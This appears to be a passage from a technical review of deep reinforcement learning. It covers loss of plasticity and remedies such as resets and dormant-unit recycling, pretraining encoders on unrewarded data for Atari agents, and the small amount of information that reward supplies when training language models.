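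"The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning" proposes resetting the last layers to random weights at intervals while keeping the replay memory. On Atari 100k, resetting only the final layer of SPR every 20,000 steps raised its interquartile mean score from 0.380 to 0.478 and its mean score from 0.578 to 0.911. At four updates per step, resets improved performance by more than 40%.

SPR already has a training signal that doesn't depend on reward, but this had not protected it from damage. On Atari, resetting only the final layer worked better than resetting more of the network. Apparently the useful knowledge was in the layers below, and much of the damage was in the final layer, which turned their features into values.

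Sparse reward can make this failure look like poor exploration. In a task where an agent must swing up a pole and gets no reward until it succeeds, one agent that learned from images kept scoring near zero, even though it had reached the goal in about 2% of the attempts in its replay memory. With resets, it learned a nearly optimal policy. DQN's failure to learn from the key in Montezuma's Revenge may be similar, though it had far fewer successes to learn from.

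A theory published in April 2026 offers another reason why new data might have too little effect. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, analyse an agent that fits all its stored data after each episode. The mix of data $\mu$ in its memory changes as

$$\mu^{k+1}=\frac{k}{k+1}\,\mu^{k}+\frac{1}{k+1}\,d^{k+1}$$

where $d^{k+1}$ is the data from the newest episode. After 1,000 episodes, a new one makes up only a thousandth of the total. If the network has already fitted the older data, the gradient from new experience shrinks in the same proportion. Wu and colleagues also identify a second problem, a loss of rank in the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that describes how an update on one input changes the predictions on others. Random starting weights normally give this matrix full rank, but an agent that starts each round from its previous weights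 has no such guarantee.

The shrinking gradient applies only partly to a standard DQN. Its replay memory stops growing after a million transitions, 2% of the way through a full run, so the share of new data stops falling. The gradient equation also includes a term for changes in the targets, and this term disappears only on the last step of an episode. The theory fits Atari 100k better because the memory never fills. As a remedy, Wu and colleagues sample recent transitions more often, which improved a Double DQN in Demon Attack, Phoenix and Breakout. In a simulated humanoid task, favouring old transitions made the gradients smaller and performance worse. These results show that an agent can gain from reweighting the rewards it already has, though three Atari games are a small test.

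### Dormant units and moving targets

Sokar and colleagues found that the share of dormant units in a DQN rises steadily during training, and rises faster with more updates per step. A unit that becomes dormant usually stays dormant. Removing dormant units during training did not affect the agent's score, so any harm they do must come from limiting what the network can learn later.

"The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning" tests what makes units dormant by training an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With fixed labels, the number of dormant units fell during training. When the labels were shuffled periodically, it rose sharply after each shuffle. Each label can carry up to 3.3 bits, far more than a typical Atari reward, so units can become dormant even when the training signal is rich. Networks trained on a fixed dataset of Atari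 play also developed dormant units as long as their targets kept changing, but with fixed random targets the number of dormant units fell. Changing targets therefore seem to contribute more to dormancy than changing data.

A network can lose plasticity, the ability to learn new targets, even when its targets are perfectly accurate and it does not produce them itself. This can happen because an improving agent has to track a changing value function. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023) saved an agent's policy every 10 million frames as it learned Up'n Down, an Atari driving game. They then trained a network to predict the returns of each policy in order, using complete returns from real play rather than estimates. A network that kept its weights from one policy to the next learned more and more slowly, while one that started with new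 weights each time could fit every policy.

Sokar and colleagues' remedy, ReDo, periodically gives dormant units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero. This barely changes the network's predictions but lets it use the units again. They tested ReDo on 17 Atari games for 10 million frames. An ordinary DQN's performance collapsed as the number of updates per step rose from 0.25 to 2, whereas a DQN with ReDo could benefit from extra updates. At one update per step, ReDo also beat periodic resets and weight decay. Recycling active or randomly chosen units ruined performance, so the benefit depends on choosing dormant ones. Making the network two or four times as wide left the share of dormant units about the same.

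### Whether the symptoms cause the failures

Sparse reward, changing targets and heavy reuse of data can all produce the same symptoms, so a low rank or a high share of dormant units does not identify the cause. Lyle and colleagues' results in Montezuma's Revenge support the claim that reward is too sparse. The shuffled labels, the comparison with full returns and the failed robot's replay memory suggest value learning and overtraining as causes. Some of these symptoms may also do little harm.

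Testing this requires a change that restores plasticity and leaves everything else alone. Resets fall short, since they disrupt the agent's play and so change what it explores. Nikishin and colleagues' plasticity injection avoids this problem. At a chosen moment, they freeze the dense and output layers $h_\theta$ and add two identical copies of a new, randomly initialised set:

$$Q(x)=h_\theta(\phi(x))+h_{\theta'_1}(\phi(x))-h_{\theta'_2}(\phi(x))$$

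where $\phi$ is the convolutional encoder, which continues to train. Only $\theta'_1$ changes from then on, so the two new terms cancel at first and every prediction stays the same. The number of trainable weights also stays the same. If the score then rises above that of an untouched agent, the old layers had probably lost plasticity.

They applied this to a Double DQN on 57 Atari games, with three runs per game. In Phoenix, the agent without injection had stopped improving, and injection doubled its final score. In Space Invaders, the injected agent improved faster late in training. In both games, the reward was informative enough for a higher score than the original network could reach. Injection made no difference in Assault, where the agent stalls at about 2,800 points because scoring higher requires an action that was irrelevant until then. The researchers attribute that plateau to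 exploration. Injection did not help in Robotank either, where the agent was still learning normally.

Bu, Peng and colleagues reported in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (September 2026) that agents can keep learning with most of their units dormant. They trained simulated robots with critics 2,048 units wide. On HalfCheetah, a running task with a reward at every step, more than three quarters of the critic's units were dormant at 16 updates per step, but the robot kept improving. On other tasks, the value estimates grew until training broke down.

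Bu and colleagues then tested which measurements, taken after 15,000 steps, could predict a breakdown within 80,000. The scores give the probability that a measurement ranks a run that fails above one that doesn't, so 0.5 is chance:

| Measurement | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the value estimates | 0.780 | 0.978 |
| Fall in rank since learning began | 0.792 | 0.935 |
| Share of dormant units | 0.381 | 0.372 |

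Dormancy did not help predict the breakdown. The fall in rank was informative, but it began at about the same time as the growth in value estimates, so it may be another effect of unstable value learning. Dormancy may still harm performance, because periodically resetting the HalfCheetah critic raised the final score in all six paired runs. Preventing the breakdown did not guarantee good performance. On Walker2d, layer normalisation eliminated the breakdown, but where neither version broke down, the normalised critic ended with about a third of the ordinary critic's score. These results come from robot control with unusually large critics, and a small trial with DQNs on simplified Atari games did not produce the mix of stable and failing runs that the method needs.

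In October 2026, Bordne and Biedenkapp tested whether a less reliable signal speeds up the loss of plasticity. They added random noise to the observations and actions of three simulated robots. On a difficult running task for a four-legged robot, noisy observations led to greater loss of plasticity and more failed runs. On an easier task for a two-legged walker, noise helped preserve plasticity, but the more plastic agents tended to score slightly lower.

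The loss of plasticity was greatest early in training, and resets helped more as observation noise increased. At the highest noise level on the four-legged task, the ordinary agent's value estimates grew out of control, which did more damage than the gradual loss of plasticity.

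## Training on unrewarded data first and reward second

Pretraining gives a network useful features before it learns from reward, whereas resets and recycled units repair a network that training has already damaged. An encoder, or a whole agent, first learns from recorded play, video or text without reward, and reinforcement learning then tunes it. Shelhamer and colleagues' pretraining on random play was an early, small-scale version, and proto-value networks followed the same order. Developers of language models now use this approach on a far larger scale.

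### SGI's three objectives

In *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Schwarzer, Rajkumar and colleagues (2021) pretrained an encoder for each of the 26 Atari 100k games and then gave the agent the usual 100,000 steps of rewarded play. Their method, SGI, combines three tasks, none of which uses the game score:

- **S** is the SPR loss described earlier, which trains the network to predict the features of the next screens.
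- **G**, for goals, is a form of Q-learning with invented rewards. The program takes the features of a screen up to 50 steps ahead, adds noise and treats the result as a goal. The network learns which actions lead towards it.
- **I**, for inverse modelling, asks which action the agent took between two successive screens.

For the goal task, the program measures how close the current features $z$ are to the goal $g$ by the angle between them:

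$$c(z,g)=\exp\big(2\cos(z,g)-2\big)$$

The closeness is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. The invented reward depends on how much the closeness changes from one screen to the next. For instance, if a step raises the cosine from 0.5 to 0.8, the closeness rises from 0.37 to 0.67.

Combining the tasks matters because a network could satisfy both S and G by giving every screen identical features, and pretraining has no value loss to discourage this. Schwarzer and colleagues found that an agent pretrained on S alone had an interquartile mean (IQM) score of 0.007 after the rewarded stage, compared with 0.242 for an agent with no pretraining. An agent pretrained on G alone scored 0.060. Inverse modelling (I) cannot succeed with identical features, and agents pretrained on it scored 0.435 when it was used alone and 0.567 when it was combined with S and G. Adding the third task to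 S and I, or to G and I, did not give a statistically significant gain.

### What the recordings contained

Schwarzer and colleagues compared four sets of recorded play. All the agents in this table have the same residual network and keep the SPR loss during the rewarded stage:

| Data | Steps per game | Who played | IQM | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | | 0.242 | 0.343 |
| Random | 6 million | A random policy that holds each action for a while | 0.302 | 0.326 |
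| Exploratory | 6 million | An agent that seeks outcomes it cannot predict | 0.363 | 0.456 |
| Weak | 5 million | Five DQNs, each in its first million steps | 0.510 | 0.589 |
| Mixed | 3 million | A DQN, sampled throughout its training | 0.567 | 0.679 |

Even recordings of random play helped in 16 of the 26 games. Skilled play is not essential, because the DQNs that produced the Weak data had a mean normalised score of only 0.056. The exploratory agents scored only slightly lower, at 0.042, but their recordings were much less useful. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that the Weak data contain more transitions that matter for the task. Across games and data sets, final scores were higher when the player in the recordings scored more often, although the benefit levelled off.

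SGI does not use the score in the Weak and Mixed recordings, but the DQNs that made those recordings learned from it, so reward had already influenced which screens appear. Only the Random and Exploratory data are free of reward's influence, and they account for a smaller gain.

The pretraining method also mattered. Augmented Temporal Contrast, pretrained on the Mixed data with the same encoder, reached an IQM of 0.235, no better than an agent without pretraining. It made as many passes over the data as SGI, so extra computation alone cannot explain SGI's results. Pretraining only by imitating the recorded actions worked surprisingly well, with an IQM of 0.481 after the rewarded stage.

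### Reward with a better start

In one ablation, Schwarzer and colleagues removed the SPR loss from the rewarded stage, leaving only the Q-learning loss. The IQM was 0.139 from random weights and 0.448 after SGI pretraining on the Mixed data. Both agents had the same network and the same amount of rewarded play, so the difference must come from the starting weights. With this algorithm, two hours of rewarded play does not produce features as good as those from SGI pretraining. This is not a limit on reward in general, since Chen and colleagues' ensemble later reached 1.070 from random weights with the same amount of play and no reward-free signal.

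The rewarded stage can also damage good features. When all the weights could change at the normal rate, SGI's IQM was 0.453. Freezing the encoder raised it to 0.510, and cutting the encoder's learning rate to a hundredth of normal raised it to 0.567. Schwarzer and colleagues suspect that early gradients overwrite the pretrained features, fitting them to value functions that soon become outdated. The SPR loss was active too, so reward may not have caused all the damage.

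Pretraining helped mainly in larger networks. With DQN's three convolutional layers, the median was 0.423 after pretraining on the Mixed data, compared with 0.415 for the SPR agent, which is roughly the same agent without pretraining. With the residual encoder, pretraining raised the median from 0.343 to 0.679. An encoder with about five times as many parameters reached a median of 0.753 and an IQM of 0.745, though it also had twice as much pretraining data.

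This is close to the test proposed earlier of whether the training signal limits how large a network can usefully be, and the gap did grow with network size. The standard residual encoder's output has the same 7 × 7 × 64 shape as a DQN's, so the troublesome connection to the dense layer was no bigger than before. Pretraining must have helped in some other way, probably by training layers that two hours of play could not train. But both agents used the SPR loss during the rewarded stage, so the comparison across network sizes does not include an agent trained on reward alone.

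### Counting the pretraining play

Atari 100k counts only the last 100,000 steps. Adding the pretraining frames back in changes the picture considerably. Take SGI with the Mixed data, where each agent step covers four frames:

| What counts as play | Agent steps | Frames | Time at 60 frames a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded stage | 0.1 million | 0.4 million | 1.9 hours |
| Rewarded stage and the recordings used | 3.1 million | 12.4 million | 57 hours |
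| Rewarded stage and the DQN's whole run | 50.1 million | 200.4 million | 38.7 days |

The total in the second row is 31 times the official budget. The total in the third is about 500 times the budget, because producing its recordings required training a DQN for 50 million steps, and the recordings come from points throughout that training. The Weak data take only 5 million steps to produce, which brings the total to 5.1 million steps, or 94 hours.

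Pretraining gains SGI's agent little if the training of the DQNs that produced its data is also counted. Schwarzer and colleagues estimate that the DQNs behind the Mixed data had a median score of at most 0.618 and a mean of at most 1.266. SGI's agent finished with a median of 0.679 and a mean of 1.149. Rainbow matched a DQN's final median after 7 million frames without pretraining, though on a different set of games.

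The right count depends on the purpose. If recordings already exist, only the new play should count, because only it costs money. If the question is how much reward an agent needs, random play shouldn't count, since nobody has to score it. For a new game with no recordings, the full total is the right figure.

Some methods use far more unrewarded play. CPT, which rewards an agent for exploring, took 4 billion steps, or more than eight years of play. In Schwarzer and colleagues' comparison, it had a median of 0.809 before any fine-tuning on the score and beat the human reference in 12 of the 26 games. Surviving and reaching new screens evidently earns points in many Atari games. SGI also needs computing time that isn't reflected in the step count. Pretraining each encoder took one to three days on a graphics processor, and each run of the rewarded stage took four to 12 hours.

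### Encoders trained on photographs

The demands of pretraining would matter less if the same encoder worked for every game. An obvious candidate is a general image encoder trained once on photographs.

In *Pretrained Encoders are All You Need*, Khan, Srivatsa and colleagues (2021) tested CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions, on Atari screens without further training. Like Anand and colleagues, they measured how well a linear classifier could recover facts about the game from the network's features, which for CLIP are 512 numbers per image. Given the whole screen as one image, CLIP did better on average than an autoencoder trained on the games themselves. Given four enlarged quarters of the screen as well, it beat the best of Anand and colleagues' methods on average. With 16 smaller patches added, it won in all but two games, by an average of 5%.

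This is impressive for a network with no training on the games, but the winning version has 21 × 512 = 10,752 features, which may explain some of its advantage. The improvement with smaller patches is also consistent with the trouble encoders have with balls and missiles. Khan and colleagues did not train an agent to play, and the earlier comparison of Augmented Temporal Contrast with ST-DIM suggests that how well an encoder recovers facts does not reliably predict how well an agent will play with it.

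Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning Through Adaptively Pretrained Visual Encoder*, did test game play. They trained an 18-layer residual network to match differently altered copies of the same photograph, then put it into DreamerV3. They froze the first three of the network's four stages and let the last adapt. They report scores better than or comparable to the original DreamerV3's on four Atari games. They chose only a few games because Atari screens look so unlike photographs.

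The gains were larger in robot simulations with more realistic images. On three tasks after 100,000 steps, the mean score rose from 459 to 837, slightly above the 816 of a standard agent that received the robot's exact state. A good encoder can therefore remove most of the disadvantage of learning from images, at least in these tasks. But DreamerV3 already learns from reconstructing the screen, so the experiment doesn't show how much an encoder trained on photographs would help an agent that learns only from reward.

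*Visual Encoders for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning in Modern Video Games* (2023) uses frozen encoders from CLIP, DINOv2, FocalNet and the image generator Stable Diffusion to train agents on newer games. The agents imitate recorded play, so the paper tests training on unrewarded data but not the reward training that would follow.

### Which objectives transfer to new games

Stooke and colleagues found only limited transfer when they trained an encoder on seven Atari games and tested it on an eighth, though pretraining on Atari might still suit Atari better than pretraining on photographs. The limited transfer is partly due to how much Atari games vary. When they trained one encoder on four simulated-robot tasks, with only 20,000 updates, it worked at least as well as end-to-end training on four new tasks.

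Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared pre-training objectives using the same network and data. They trained a 50-layer residual encoder on 200,000 transitions from each of 50 games, all from the first fifth of DQN training. They then froze the encoder, attached new upper layers and trained these either by imitating 50,000 frames of expert play or by running Rainbow for 50,000 steps.

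The test games fell into three groups: the original 50, ten new games of familiar types such as shooting and mazes, and five with quite different tasks, such as matching colours in Klax. The results depended on what the pretraining objective used:

| Objective uses | Example | Original games | Similar new games | Very different games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single images | Match two altered copies of a screen | Helps | Helps | Helps |
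| Video | Match screens a few steps apart | Helps more | Helps more | Helps more |
| Video and actions | Imitate the recorded player | Further gain | Further gain | Little or no further gain |
| Video, actions and rewards | Offline Q-learning | Best | Behind video and actions | Behind video and actions |

Training on reward produced the best features for games the encoder had already seen, but those features transferred less well to other games. Kim and colleagues illustrate why with an encoder trained on Space Invaders, which learns to find the player's ship and the enemies. This is useful in Assault, another shooting game, but not in Surround, where the player has to avoid trails.

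This seems to conflict with Kumar and colleagues' finding that offline Q-learning produced better features for new games than contrastive matching did. But they trained on 400 million transitions, while Kim and colleagues trained on 10 million. Learning general features from reward may require a lot of varied data. The choice of new games also matters, judging by the difference between Assault and Surround.

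When Kim and colleagues used more skilled play, recorded later in the DQNs' training, scores rose on the original games but not reliably on new ones. They think skilled Atari play is repetitive and shows the encoder fewer situations. Larger data sets also helped on the original games and had mixed effects on new ones, although the researchers made only a tenth as many passes over the largest set.

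Encoders pretrained on video slightly outperformed networks trained end-to-end from random weights, even though the pretrained encoders were frozen. The agents had only 50,000 transitions for adaptation, so this result shows a faster start, but not that the pretrained agents would still be ahead after 50 million steps, when reward has had more time to train the end-to-end networks' encoders.

### Language models and the small amount of information in reward

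The same method has had its greatest success with text. A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or part of one, across an enormous body of writing. Reinforcement learning then trains it with rewards for correct answers to problems. LeCun argues for dividing training in this way.

The difference in information is large. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates about 3 bits of model capacity per token of pretraining text, assuming that GPT-4 has a trillion parameters of about 30 bits each and trained on ten trillion tokens. In practice, parameters seem to hold less than 30 bits. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured 3.95 bits per parameter in a small language model trained on random sequences, which it could only memorise. At that rate, the estimate falls to about 0.4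 bits per token.

Reward supplies far less information than pretraining. Marking an answer right or wrong provides at most one bit, however long the answer is. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* notes that one attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. An attempt of 100,000 tokens therefore yields at most 0.00001 bits per token, 40,000 times less than the lower pretraining figure.

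*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) gives the limit on information from reward as $k\,H(R)$ for a problem with $k$ sampled answers, where $H(R)$ is the entropy of the reward. In one experiment, a model answered 7,500 school mathematics problems four times in each of three rounds. The rewards for these 90,000 answers could supply at most one bit each, or 90,000 bits in total. At the model's initial success rate of 76%, each reward carried about 0.8 bits, and this amount fell as the model improved.

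They then asked how small a change to the model could hold what it learned. Their method leaves every weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds a correction:

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^\top$$

$U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the main directions of $W$, and the matrices $P_i$ are random and fixed. Training changes only the numbers $v_i$, which many layers can share. Reinforcement learning with 13 of these numbers, 208 bits in total, raised the accuracy of a model with 7.6 billion parameters from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 numbers on worked solutions reached only 83%.

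Some of that jump may reflect the test conditions, since the same model started at 88.2% in a second set-up and rose to 91.8%. The gains on harder problems are more convincing. Across six mathematics tests, the average rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained numbers, and to 55.2% with all 7.6 billion trained. Morris and colleagues also say this family of models may have seen similar problems during pretraining.

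Their explanation is that reward contains few bits, but those bits concern whether the answer is correct. Over many attempts, whatever leads to correct answers correlates with reward, and everything else averages out. A worked solution contains many more bits, but nothing in it marks which ones matter, so the model learns the wording along with the method.

Tan and colleagues measured this difference directly by training the same small set of added weights on three-digit addition with either supervised learning or reinforcement learning. At equal accuracy, supervised learning stored about three times as much information specific to the training examples as reinforcement learning did. They also hid two-digit secrets in some of the answers. Supervised learning stored 92% of the secret bits, while reinforcement learning stored none because the model rarely or never guessed a secret and so never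 earned a reward for one.

### A starting policy as well as features

The secrets pose the same problem as the key in Montezuma's Revenge, on a smaller scale. Reward can strengthen only what the agent already does occasionally. A language model that solves 76% of its problems gets informative rewards from the first batch, and 208 bits can be enough to make it more reliably use methods it already has. A DQN with random weights has no such methods, so it has to learn from reward both what to look at and what to do.

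Pretraining on text supplies both features and a policy that sometimes succeeds. It does not seem to increase how much the network can memorise. Tan and colleagues found that weights added to a frozen random network could memorise as much as weights added to a pretrained one, once the scale of the output could adjust.

Atari results allow a rough comparison between the benefits of learned features and a starting policy. Imitation pretraining provides both, whereas SGI mainly provides features. On the Mixed data, SGI scored 0.567 and imitation scored 0.481, so good features apparently helped at least as much as a mediocre policy in these games. But random play already earns some points in most of the 26 games. Montezuma's Revenge would be a harder test, because an agent whose encoder recognises the key still has to learn how to reach it.

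Language models don't provide that test either. A network learning to write from reward alone would almost never produce a correct answer at the start, so it would fail for lack of reward even if it could have learned good features from reward.
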